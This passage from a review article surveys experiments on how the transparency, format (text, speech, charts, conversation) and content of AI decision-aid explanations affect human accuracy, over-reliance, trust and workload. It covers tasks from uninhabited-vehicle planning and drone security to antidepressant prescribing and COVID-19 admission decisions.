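| Time for correct decisions | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |
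| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |

High transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity and sped up correct decisions. (A summary table in the paper swaps the two overall hit rates, but the paper's detailed figures and statistical tests agree with the table above.) Among students who saw no stated confidence, high transparency raised the number of right recommendations accepted from about 64 to about 68 of every 75. These students accepted about 7 of every 25 wrong recommendations with either display, so their share of correct decisions rose by nearly five percentage points, from about 82%.

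That gain looks more modest beside the 20 practice missions the students did without the aid, in which they chose the right vehicle 82% to 84% of the time. The low-transparency aid made them faster but apparently no more accurate, and only the high-transparency display raised their accuracy, by a few percentage points. The comparison is rough and, if anything, favours the aid, because the students did the practice missions first, while they were still learning.

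The extra charts did not make the work feel harder. Rated workload fell by about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, a statistically reliable but small difference of no more than 0.2 standard deviations.

In this experiment, the students' bias (c) became more negative with high transparency because they accepted more correct recommendations. They accepted wrong ones no more often, although Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice, the best c for these students was between about −0.5 and −0.6, so high transparency moved them closer to it. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad, the best c is 0, and they moved further away.

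More worryingly, correct rejections did not improve. The high-transparency display included enough information for students to find every mistake the aid made, yet they still accepted more than a quarter of its wrong recommendations. They may have used the charts mainly to confirm the advice, for example by glancing at the green borders, which could also be wrong when the aid was wrong. Their faster decisions are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not track where they looked.

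### The system's confidence shown beside its advice

Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether confidence information and high transparency work better together than separately, and found no such benefit. Students who saw the aid's confidence did no better overall on any measure than those who did not, with either display. The combination might have been expected to help people decide when to check, since a participant has more reason to study the charts if the aid is only "somewhat" confident.

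However, participants did use the information. When the aid was "highly" confident, they accepted 91% of right recommendations, compared with 87% when it was "somewhat" confident, but they rejected only 64% of wrong ones, compared with 74%. They also decided faster when the aid was highly confident (10.3 seconds against 12.0) and rated their workload slightly lower. Sensitivity hardly differed, so lower confidence made participants more reluctant to accept advice but no better at judging it. Half the recommendations carried each label, and the effects roughly cancelled out overall.

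Based on these rates, the students made the right choice on about 88% of the highly confident missions, slightly below the 90% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. On the somewhat confident missions, they were right about 82% of the time, far above the 60% they would have scored by always accepting. Checking therefore raised their scores on the somewhat confident missions and slightly lowered them on the highly confident ones. Checking highly confident recommendations might still be worthwhile where one wrong acceptance could cause a collision.

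Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no clear effect of stated confidence. In their second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that recommended turns. Half of them also saw a confidence figure between 65% and 80%. The students who saw the figure followed 75% of the recommended turns, compared with 72% for those who didn't. They also followed more of the wrong recommendations (61% compared with 51%), but this difference could easily be due to chance, because there were so few students and each received only eight wrong recommendations.

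The confidence figures in that experiment also understated how much the aid's reliability varied. Recommendations with a stated confidence of 75% to 80% were always right, while those at 65% to 69% were wrong 41% of the time. A gap of about 10 points in stated confidence corresponded to one of about 40 points in accuracy, so anyone who took the numbers literally had little reason to treat the two groups differently. An earlier study with pilots did find that confidence information reduced over-reliance. But as Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy.

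Explaining how an aid works before the task may have more effect than showing a number during it. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, 72 students learned in advance that the aid took into account the collision regulations, which normally favour turning right. When the aid correctly recommended a left turn, the students complied 61% of the time, compared with 48% in a previous study without this instruction. They followed wrong recommendations 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the previous study. However, the comparison is between separate studies, and the researchers had also changed the aid's algorithm, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

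### Earlier and later experiments

Some of the first experiments of this kind used displays from IMPACT, a US military research project on managing several vehicles at once. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of transparency. For each mission the aid offered a preferred plan and a second plan, and it was wrong on three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. However, with only three wrong recommendations at each level, the experiment provided little evidence of how well any individual rejected bad advice.

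In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar aid in a base-defense task. Tatasciore and colleagues count both experiments among those in which transparency improved accuracy without requiring more time or effort. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, reports that trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the display added information about uncertainty.

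Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues reported a contrary result in 2021. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary of the experiment, greater transparency about the system's reasoning led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people an aid that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. A medium-transparency display showed the aid's final scores, and a high-transparency display also showed how the aid had calculated them. With medium transparency, people using the less reliable aid had a lower hit rate, but high transparency removed this difference. High transparency also lowered the NASA-TLX workload score from 57.6 to 53.0 and cut the time for correct decisions from 18.0 to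 13.5 seconds. People's confidence in their correct decisions did not change.

That experiment defined a hit more strictly, requiring participants to accept the right plan and also say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better spotting of harmless mistakes rather than greater willingness to accept good advice.

People still over-relied on the better aid when the display was highly transparent. Among people with the high-transparency display, those using the 65% aid rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, while those using the 90% aid rejected 65%. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because the broader statistical test found no interaction and the 90% aid gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations. But the pattern is plausible, because people who rarely find a mistake have less reason to keep looking,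 even if the display would reveal one clearly.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let participants choose whether to see a detailed, high-transparency display, reasoning that people who deliberately open it are more likely to read it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants chose it on only 39% and 43% of missions. In the first, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. In the second, 21 of the 88 students never chose it. Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than a fixed display of either kind.

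Fixed high transparency also did not significantly improve overall sensitivity in either experiment. In the first, the researchers mixed low- and high-transparency missions in the same block, which may have stopped students from settling into a method. In the second, each display had its own block, and an advantage appeared only among students who used the displays in the third and last block. People may need practice before the detail helps them. When the researchers combined six experiments from their series, high transparency did improve sensitivity on average, but again by increasing hits and not correct rejections.

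Another idea is to warn people when their trust in the aid is inappropriate. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment in which such a warning told participants to take their time and check the display carefully. High transparency again improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust. The warning did not improve accuracy, either alone or by strengthening the effect of transparency, possibly because it didn't tell participants where to look.

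### Does understanding cost effort?

These results conflict with the intuition that people pay for a better understanding with more effort. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give that intuition a mathematical form. The information bottleneck is a method for compressing information while keeping the parts that help predict something of interest. It looks for the explanation that maximises:

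I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

Here X is the full detail, Z is the compressed explanation, and Y is what the user wants to predict. I(Y;Z) is the number of bits the explanation gives about Y. The explanation's complexity, I(X;Z), is the number of bits it keeps from the original detail. A larger β penalises complexity more and so produces a simpler explanation.

The researchers applied this to a grid of 25 squares, each with a value between −1 and +1 that an automated agent would earn by crossing it. Showing every square separately takes about 4.6 bits. Grouping the squares into eight equal regions takes 3 bits, and treating the whole grid as one region takes none. Grouping loses the differences within each region. If a region contains squares worth 0.4 and 0.6, the explanation gives 0.5 for both. The researchers measured this loss, called distortion, as the average squared error. Grouping squares with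 similar values loses little, while cutting the grid into vertical strips can lose a lot at the same complexity. Using both kinds of grouping let them vary complexity and distortion separately.

In an online experiment, 51 people saw such groupings, then ranked features by importance, drew the best route and rated their workload. Understanding was worse when distortion was higher, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.97. Workload rose with complexity, but less consistently. The correlation was 0.53 for a grid with randomly placed values and a non-significant 0.23 for one whose values changed smoothly. A second experiment, in which 47 people learned the values of colours, found weaker relationships. Neither correlation between complexity and workload was significant until the researchers combined the data and allowed for differences between people. The drawn routes were not significantly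 related to distortion.

The experiments support the link between distortion and understanding better than the link between complexity and workload. They also provide no evidence about agreement, because participants received no recommendations to accept or reject.

On a simple reading, the theory predicts that the high-transparency vehicle display should be more tiring, since it contains more information. A 2025 experiment provides the most useful test. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, both with and without recommendations. The medium display showed the system's final scores, and the high one added its workings. Averaged over missions with and without recommendations, the results were:

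| Extra information | Workload (0 to 100) | Time for correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 14.2 s |
| Medium | 59.3 | 19.9 s |
| High | 52.9 | 15.7 s |

The increase from none to medium fits the prediction that more information takes more effort to use. It may also have occurred because students with extra information had to judge whether it was accurate, which the first group did not have to do. The fall from medium to high is harder to reconcile with the prediction, but it probably occurred because the workings saved effort. To check a final score of 30 minutes, a student with the medium display had to find the storm and do the addition, while one with the high display could see "20 + 10" and a storm symbol.

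In the grid experiment, the explanation was the only source of information, so more explanation gave people more to absorb. In the vehicle task, the raw data are always on the map, and an explanation can replace calculations that people would otherwise do themselves. The theory could account for this if its measure of complexity included the work that remains after reading the explanation. Nobody has calculated the complexity of the vehicle displays in bits, so the vehicle results contradict the theory's simple prediction but not its mathematics.

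Extra information can still cause problems if it is hard to interpret. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (2016) reports that rated workload in the convoy task described earlier fell slightly as the aid showed more of its reasoning, although the other measures of workload did not show this decrease. The highest level of transparency added ambiguous information, which increased effort and made participants more complacent.

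### Students and a choice between two plans

The two-plan task is useful because the right answer is always known and the same person can make a hundred decisions with each display, which would be hard to arrange in a control room.

But the task makes rejection unusually easy, because a student who rejects Plan A automatically gets Plan B, which is right whenever Plan A is wrong. An air traffic controller who rejects heading 120 still has to find a safe alternative, perhaps with little time left. This extra work could make professionals more inclined to accept doubtful advice than these experiments suggest. The task also cannot show whether an explanation helps someone repair a flawed plan, since participants can only choose between two plans.

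Students can show whether a newcomer understands a display, but they lack the experience that might help a professional notice that a recommendation looks wrong before any explanation appears. The students also had only one task. Tatasciore and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments from the same group, high transparency did not offset the loss of accuracy caused by a second task or severe time pressure. Studies with experts have also generally found that transparency helps, but the experts were often supervising an automated system rather than judging one recommendation at a time.

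Most of the Australian experiments tested similar versions of one display. In the 2024 experiment, moving from low to high transparency added verdicts, charts, numbers and green borders all at once. The repeated gain in hits is good evidence that this combination helps people accept sound advice, but it does not show which part helps or whether the same information would work as well in sentences.

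## Experiments that compare text, graphics, speech and conversation

A chart and a sentence about the same recommendation often differ in content as well as format, as the diagram and the written explanation did for the converging aircraft. Researchers can attribute an effect to format only if they have ruled out a difference in content.

Two displays with the same facts can make different facts easy to find. A controller can see on a diagram how wide the safe range is, but would have to work it out from a list of safe headings. This difference is an effect of format, but if one version leaves facts out, adds advice or chooses which facts the user sees, the comparison also measures the effect of content.

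The seven experiments below vary widely in how well they avoided this problem. Two concern safety-critical subjects, drone security and automated driving, though no participant operated a vehicle in either. A third concerns non-urgent health advice. The other four concern online claims, egg cooking, loans and factory management.

### The same facts as text, speech or charts

In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) asked 375 people to rate four online claims each on a scale from 1 (not credible) to 100 (credible). Five groups had help from an automated system, and a sixth had none. The explanation always followed the same template, which gave the system's verdict, the probability that the claim was true, the number of articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources. One group read this text,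 another heard a synthetic voice read it aloud, and a third saw two bar charts and a pie chart. The other two saw the charts together with either the text or the voice. The study counted a rating as accurate if it fell in the correct quarter of the scale.

| Format | Participants | Accurate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 80 | 34.1% |
| Charts | 57 | 38.6% |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 61 | 49.6% |
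| Charts and speech | 57 | 55.3% |
| Speech | 58 | 55.6% |

Every format except charts alone did significantly better than no help. The comparison between text and speech is the least confounded because both used the same words. Speech did eight percentage points better, perhaps because listeners cannot skim, but with fewer than 250 ratings in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

The poor result for charts is harder to interpret because the charts may have left out the most important content, the recommendation. The three charts showed the probability, the article counts and the source ratings, but the paper's description of them does not mention the recommendation. People who saw only the charts apparently had to infer "somewhat credible" from a percentage, while the other groups read or heard it.

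The system was also right every time, so accuracy in this experiment is the same as agreement, and a voice that persuaded people to accept everything would have scored best. Overall accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first claim to 63.2% on the fourth, probably because participants learned to follow the system, since four claims are hardly enough to become a better judge of credibility. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

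A later study, *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), compared how different explanation formats affect workload. Its 213 participants adjusted a simulated egg cooker to produce a soft-boiled egg, with five attempts per egg. They could change settings such as the egg's mass and its starting temperature. The recommended starting values came from Bayesian optimisation, which tries a few combinations of settings and uses the results to predict which others will work well. The researchers made some of these values slightly wrong so that participants had to correct them.

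The explanation told people which settings to leave alone and which to change. One group saw it as a bar chart, another as rules with a range for each setting, and the third as sentences. GPT-4, a language model, wrote the sentences from the same information as the rules, and the researchers checked them. Each group had 71 people.

The three formats did not differ significantly in success, number of attempts, understanding, trust or workload. Mental demand, for example, averaged 59.4 out of 100 with rules, 59.6 with bars and 56.8 with sentences. The comparison between rules and sentences is nearly a pure test of format. The bars are less comparable because they showed how much each setting mattered instead of giving a range for it. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more in mental demand. A large effect of format is therefore unlikely,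 but the title's claim that format "does not matter" is too strong.

Chakraborty and colleagues also found that mental demand was lower with explanations (58.6) than without them (64.8). However, every participant cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with them, so the difference could be due to practice, the explanations or both. Practice may also have contributed to the rise in successful eggs from 29% to 54%, but it is less likely to account for all of it, because the explanations contained new hints about the right settings. This problem does not affect the comparison between formats, because all three groups followed the same order.

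The overall NASA-TLX score did not change significantly, which the researchers take as evidence that explanations add no burden. But the score may have stayed level because of how they scored the performance subscale. Mental demand, effort and frustration each fell by 6 to 8 points, and people's ratings of their own performance improved by 17 points. On the standard scale, a high performance score means poor performance, so these changes would lower the total by about 6 points if the other two subscales stayed the same. If the researchers instead counted a high score as good performance and averaged it with the rest, the improvement would cancel most of the reductions, and the total would fall by only 0.6 points. The published figures fit this second calculation better. If the researchers did use it, reported workload fell without a significant change in the total, but practice could still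 have caused the fall.

### A voice added to text in an automated car

Speech should help most when people's eyes are busy, as drivers' eyes usually are. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed 340 US drivers six short videos in which an automated car did something unexpected. In one, it stopped abruptly, and a pedestrian then crossed from behind a bus. The explanations followed Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In the pedestrian video, the first level reported a running pedestrian, the second added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the third added that the risk of hitting the pedestrian was 90%.

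At each level, one group read the explanation on the screen, and another read the same explanation and also heard a synthetic voice speak it. A seventh group received no explanation.

Adding a voice to the text had no significant effect on trust. People who heard it did slightly better on questions about what was happening on the road. Its effect on satisfaction depended on how much information the explanation contained. At the third level, which had the longest explanations, people were more satisfied with text and voice together than with text alone. People who only read the explanations were more satisfied with the two shorter versions. A voice may help with a long message because people can listen to it while they watch the traffic.

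Workload was higher at the second level than at the first or with no explanation, mainly among people who only read the text. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that these participants were working to interpret the situation. The third level contained even more information but did not raise workload significantly, so the amount of text alone cannot explain the increase.

However, the workload scores are a poor basis for comparing text with speech. The questionnaire had six items, including one on auditory demand, which the researchers removed for everyone who heard no voice. The scores are therefore averages of six ratings in the voice groups and five in the others. If people found listening easy, for example, the extra item would have lowered the average in the voice groups even if the rest of the task felt just as hard.

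Although the subject is safety-critical, the participants watched clips of 30 to 45 seconds at home. They had no car to control, no second task and no group that received speech alone, so the experiment did not test the main argument for speech, that it leaves the eyes free. It also has no bearing on agreement, because participants had no recommendation to accept or reject. The researchers thought the artificial voice might have put some people off, but synthetic voices have become much more natural since 2022.

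### Text, visuals and both for chronic pain

Designers often show both text and graphics rather than choosing one. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, 2023) tested this combination with 262 people who had experienced chronic pain. Participants described a recent flare-up in an app, which recommended material on topics such as mindfulness or managing physical activity. At first, 143 saw a text explanation and 119 saw a visual one. All participants then described a second flare-up and saw both types of explanation together.

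Most people preferred the combination of text and visuals (74% of those who had started with text and 84% of those who had started with visuals). They also rated it as more useful, but not as significantly more trustworthy, transparent, persuasive or satisfying.

These results provide little evidence about format because the two explanations had different content. The visual explanation showed which themes in the person's own description had led to the recommendation, such as fear or frustration. The text explained why those themes mattered, for instance that negative emotions can make pain feel worse and that mindfulness can reduce them. Some participants saw the visuals only as a summary of what they had typed, not as an explanation. The combination gave people more information than either version alone, and it always came second, so people may have liked the additional reasons or found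 the app easier to use by then.

People who enjoy effortful thinking trusted the combination of formats about 4 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the single format they had seen first, while the others trusted it about 2 points more. Most people in both groups still preferred the combination when asked to choose.

The study did not measure workload or decision quality, and preference is a poor substitute for either. Robbemond and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people preferred graphical explanations but were better at identifying a news article's reading time with text.

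### A conversational assistant for drone security

Conversational explanations are even harder to compare with charts, because an assistant that answers questions also chooses and summarises the evidence. The main safety-critical example is the 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which 57 people checked the outputs of a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. All had some experience of AI or machine learning, but they were not necessarily drone operators. They reviewed the alerts after the event, so no drone was in danger while they decided.

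The system was right on 14 of the 20 alerts. Participants judged each alert before and after using their display. There were three groups of 19:

- The control group saw only the system's verdict.
- The dashboard group could open charts of how each measurement generally affects the probability of an attack and which measurements mattered most for this alert. They could also see what change would have altered the verdict, and try out changes of their own.
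- The conversational group typed questions to an assistant based on Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. It ran the same analyses, summarised the results in prose and suggested further questions.

The last two rows of this table are estimates from the published averages, assuming that participants could only accept or reject each verdict.

| | Control | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
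| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switch fraction | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR (switched to right advice) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR (kept right answer against wrong advice) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Right verdicts accepted (of 14) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 6) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Of the 20 verdicts, 14 were correct, so someone who always told right verdicts from wrong ones would have had an agreement of 0.70. All three groups agreed more often than that, and the two with explanations agreed much more often. Someone who accepted every verdict would have had an accuracy of 0.70. The explanations raised people's accuracy from below that level to slightly above it.

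Nguyen and colleagues conclude, mainly from the low RSR, that conversation may increase over-reliance. The less alarming estimates in the last two rows suggest that the dashboard helped people accept more correct verdicts without accepting more wrong ones, and that the assistant led each person to accept about 0.6 more wrong verdicts than the dashboard did.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the RSR figures. An RSR of 0.11 means that people in the conversational group kept an average of at most 0.7 right answers each on the six alerts the system got wrong, but the estimates imply that they rejected 1.2 of those six verdicts. Some people may have agreed with a wrong verdict at first and rejected it after questioning the assistant, a benefit that RSR does not include. Or participants may have had more than two options, which would make the estimates inaccurate. Separate acceptance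 figures for right and wrong verdicts would resolve the discrepancy, but the paper does not report them.

The sample is also too small to show that conversation was worse than the dashboard. The researchers tested only whether the three groups differed overall. Based on the published averages and spreads, the difference in RSR between the two groups that received explanations could plausibly range from 43 points in favour of the dashboard to 7 points in favour of conversation. The differences in agreement and accuracy are even less certain.

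With 57 people, the published averages should give overall test statistics of roughly 9 for agreement and 10 for RSR, but the paper reports 34 and 38. The analysis may have counted each participant several times. In a rough recalculation, the groups still differ significantly in agreement, RSR and accuracy, but no longer in RAIR or the switch fraction.

The experiment also did not measure workload. Participants rated the assistant slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness and related qualities (4.10 against 3.90) and for their understanding of the system (3.78 against 3.68), but the researchers did not report statistical tests of these differences.

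### Why fluent answers might discourage checking

Suppose the system mistakes a harmless burst of traffic for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with data. The dashboard might show that the high data rate counted towards an attack while several other measurements counted against it. If the user instead asked an assistant for the reason, it might reply that the data rate was unusually high, as is typical of such attacks. That answer would accurately describe the system's main reason, but the user would have to ask another question to learn about the contrary evidence.

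A dashboard also makes people put the evidence together themselves, so they may notice inconsistencies in it. An assistant does this work for them, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its coherent prose also makes uncertainty less noticeable. The questions the assistant suggests influence which evidence the user looks at, an effect that a comparison of "text" with "graphics" would miss.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; "XAI" stands for explainable AI) reports similar results from a larger experiment on loan applications. In it, 306 people decided whether applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a system's advice. Some participants had a dashboard of explanations. Others had a conversational interface, with either a fixed menu of questions or a language model that accepted any question and wrote its own replies. Participants over-relied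 on the system with both interfaces, and they over-relied more when the conversational interface used the language model.

Comparing the two kinds of conversation is useful because both were about the same system. The comparison suggests that the flexible, fluent replies contributed to over-reliance, though the language model changed both how people could ask questions and how the answers were worded. The task was not safety-critical.

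He and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Someone who has asked three questions and received clear answers may feel they have examined the case, even if none of the answers helped them test the verdict. Fluent language cannot be the only cause, because the dashboard users over-relied too. Exploring any set of explanations may create the same feeling.

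Conversation could also encourage checking, since a user can ask what counts against a verdict, but few people may think to do so without a prompt. Nguyen and colleagues propose making users match the assistant's claim to a pattern in a chart before they can confirm a decision. A paper by He and colleagues cites earlier evidence that measures of this kind, called cognitive forcing functions, reduce over-reliance, but neither experiment tested them with a conversational assistant.

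### Conversation and dashboards in a factory

The best evidence on how conversation affects workload comes from *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, a 2026 study of industrial decision support. In the study, 134 managers used either a dashboard or a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both drew on the same simulated factory data, including machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. The managers completed three tasks of increasing difficulty. The first was to find the day with the lowest energy consumption.

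| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, chatbot | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Accuracy, dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Time, chatbot | 81 s | 209 s | 380 s |
| Time, dashboard | 118 s | 181 s | 339 s |
| Extra workload with dashboard (model units) | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The chatbot made the work feel easier, especially on the first task. The paper's figures show that this advantage shrank as the tasks got harder, although its discussion says the advantage disappeared. The 95% confidence interval for the hard task, 0.29 to 1.26, excludes zero. The chatbot's speed advantage did disappear after the first task. Neither interface was reliably more accurate overall.

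Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effects of difficulty can't be separated from those of practice. Dashboard users may have caught up by the third task only because they had learned where everything was. Some of the chatbot's speed also came from users copying the written task descriptions, which a manager who notices a problem on the factory floor would not have. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 copied at least part of a description into the chat, and they finished about 59 seconds faster on average than the others.

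The study provides no direct evidence on explanations of recommendations, because participants looked up data and made their own decisions. Participants also reported how willing they would be to act on what they had found. Chatbot users were no more willing than dashboard users to act on that information alone, but they were more willing if they could check it with another tool. These stated intentions may differ from what people do.

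GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also much less capable than the strongest language models of late 2026. Newer models may summarise evidence more accurately, which would make their answers safer to accept, but they may be more persuasive when wrong.

### When format is likely to matter

These experiments do not support a general ranking of formats. The most closely matched comparisons, between text and speech for online claims and between rules and sentences for egg cooking, found no clear difference. But both involved one task, no urgency and little data to look at. Format should matter least under those conditions, and it could matter more in other jobs.

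Robbemond and colleagues cite research on in-car displays, which people use while their eyes are already busy with the road. People drove better, reacted faster and had a lower mental load when information came in more than one format. That research covered information in general, and nobody has shown the same for explanations in the experiments above. Speech also helps only if people are free to listen. An air traffic controller spends much of the day listening to pilots on the radio, and could miss either a pilot's message or a spoken explanation if the two overlapped.

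Spoken explanations are slow, which matters when people have little time to decide. The spoken explanation of an online claim had about 54 words, which takes over 20 seconds at a normal speaking pace. In the uninhabited-vehicle task described earlier, participants had 25 seconds for the entire decision. Conversation is even slower, since the user has to think of a question, type it and read the reply. A familiar diagram or a very short phrase is probably better in an emergency, though none of these experiments put people under that kind of pressure.

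Charts help only people who can read them. In the factory study, managers who rated their own data skills as low were 12 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than with the dashboard, while the other managers showed no reliable difference. This result is tentative because the main planned comparison between high and low skill was not significant and people may misjudge their own ability. If it holds, experiments with the general public underestimate how useful charts are to professionals trained on a particular display.

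A chart shows many values at once, so people can compare them without having to remember them, whereas a conversation delivers them one answer at a time. The factory results fit this distinction. The chatbot's advantage was largest when managers needed a single fact, and it lost most of that advantage when they had to weigh many. For complicated recommendations, a sensible design might let people ask a question in words and then show them the chart that contains the evidence. The factory study recommends such a combination but did not test one.

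## Experiments that compare what the explanation says

In these experiments, researchers keep the recommendation the same and change the content of the explanation. An air traffic controller, for example, might be told which data led to a recommended turn, the general rule behind it, or only that the system had analysed the traffic. Most of the experiments below come from healthcare. Several included wrong recommendations, so they can also show whether the content of an explanation affects how much harm bad advice does.

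### Explanations of antidepressant recommendations

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each clinician read 17 short descriptions of patients with depression and chose a drug for each. Five descriptions had no recommendation and served as a baseline. The other 12 had a recommendation that the researchers had made up to look like the output of a machine-learning model. There were four conditions:

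- No explanation.
- An empty explanation, which the researchers call a placebo: "recommendations are based on patients' ICD-9 codes". These are standard codes for diagnoses.
- A feature-based explanation, which highlighted four aspects of the patient's medical history that had contributed to the recommendation.
- A heuristic explanation, which gave prescribing rules of thumb from two experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

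Each clinician saw every condition three times, twice with a right recommendation and once with a wrong one. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's accuracy is the average rating of the drugs they chose. Clinicians also rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Accuracy, right advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Confidence, right advice | Confidence, wrong advice |
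|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 3.64 | 3.60 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 | 3.66 | 3.65 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 | 3.62 | 3.67 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 | 3.70 | 3.57 |

Without any recommendation, accuracy was 0.357 and confidence was 3.67. Across the four conditions, wrong advice lowered average accuracy to 0.299, a statistically reliable drop. Right advice raised it to 0.384, but this increase could be due to chance.

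Accuracy was lowest (0.262) when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation, and this was the only one of the eight combinations that differed reliably from the baseline. The difference from unexplained wrong advice (0.298) was well within the range of chance, so the experiment does not show that feature-based explanations make wrong advice more harmful. Each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation of each kind, so these averages are imprecise.

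Clinicians' confidence hardly changed. They made their worst choices after wrong advice with a feature-based explanation, but were as confident as they had been without advice. So neither they nor anyone reviewing their decisions could have spotted these bad choices from their confidence.

The clinicians' larger problem was under-reliance. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but clinicians averaged 0.356 on the cases with recommendations, almost the same as without them. Even when the system recommended the specialists' top choice, clinicians scored only 0.384. Some of them may have reasonably disagreed with the recommendations, since more than one drug can suit a patient and the screen also listed four acceptable alternatives.

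Some participants may also not have been paying attention. Clinicians who described themselves as "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were "not at all familiar" with it. Someone picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Clinicians who reported more familiarity were also less accurate, so the "extremely familiar" group probably wasn't rejecting the advice because they knew better. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants over two days, partly through social media, and gave each a $20 gift card. If some people clicked through without reading, the experiment underestimates the effects of both the advice and the explanations.

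### Empty explanations as a control

Jacobs and colleagues included an empty, or "placebic", explanation to separate the effect of an explanation's content from that of its mere presence. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebic sentence about diagnosis codes, 0.262 with facts about the patient, and 0.327 with prescribing rules. Accuracy with the placebic sentence did not differ reliably from accuracy in any of the other three conditions, so these results are at most weak evidence that content matters more than mere presence, or that some content helps while other content harms.

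An empty explanation is also difficult to write. Clinicians who read the sentence about codes learned that the system worked from diagnoses. A careful reader might infer that it had little information about the patient's symptoms or preferences and give its advice less weight. One short sentence also takes less time to read than four facts or several rules, so comparing it with a real explanation mixes the effect of content with the effect of length. A better control would have as many words as the real explanation but no usable reason.

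### A severity score with and without reasons

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied CORONET, a tool already available online that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. It predicts the severity of the illness on a scale from 0 to 3, and recommends discharge below 1 and admission above it. A patient who scores 1.05 is a closer call than one who scores 2, so users can treat the score as a rough guide to the system's confidence, though it is not a measure of confidence.

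Twenty-three health professionals made decisions about ten fictional patients. They saw the recommendation and the score for every patient, and two charts as well for the last five. One chart showed where the patient's score fell among those of earlier patients, coloured by what had happened to each of them. The other showed how far each of the patient's measurements had pushed the score towards admission or discharge.

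| Median decision time | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the tool | 48 s | 38 s |
| Participant disagreed with the tool | 61 s | 84 s |

People who agreed with the tool decided about ten seconds faster when they saw the explanation, a statistically reliable difference. People who disagreed took longer with the explanation, but that increase could be due to chance. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias in the faster agreements, because an explanation may reassure people who already agree with the tool. They interpret the slower disagreements more favourably, as a sign that the explanation made people think again before overruling the tool.

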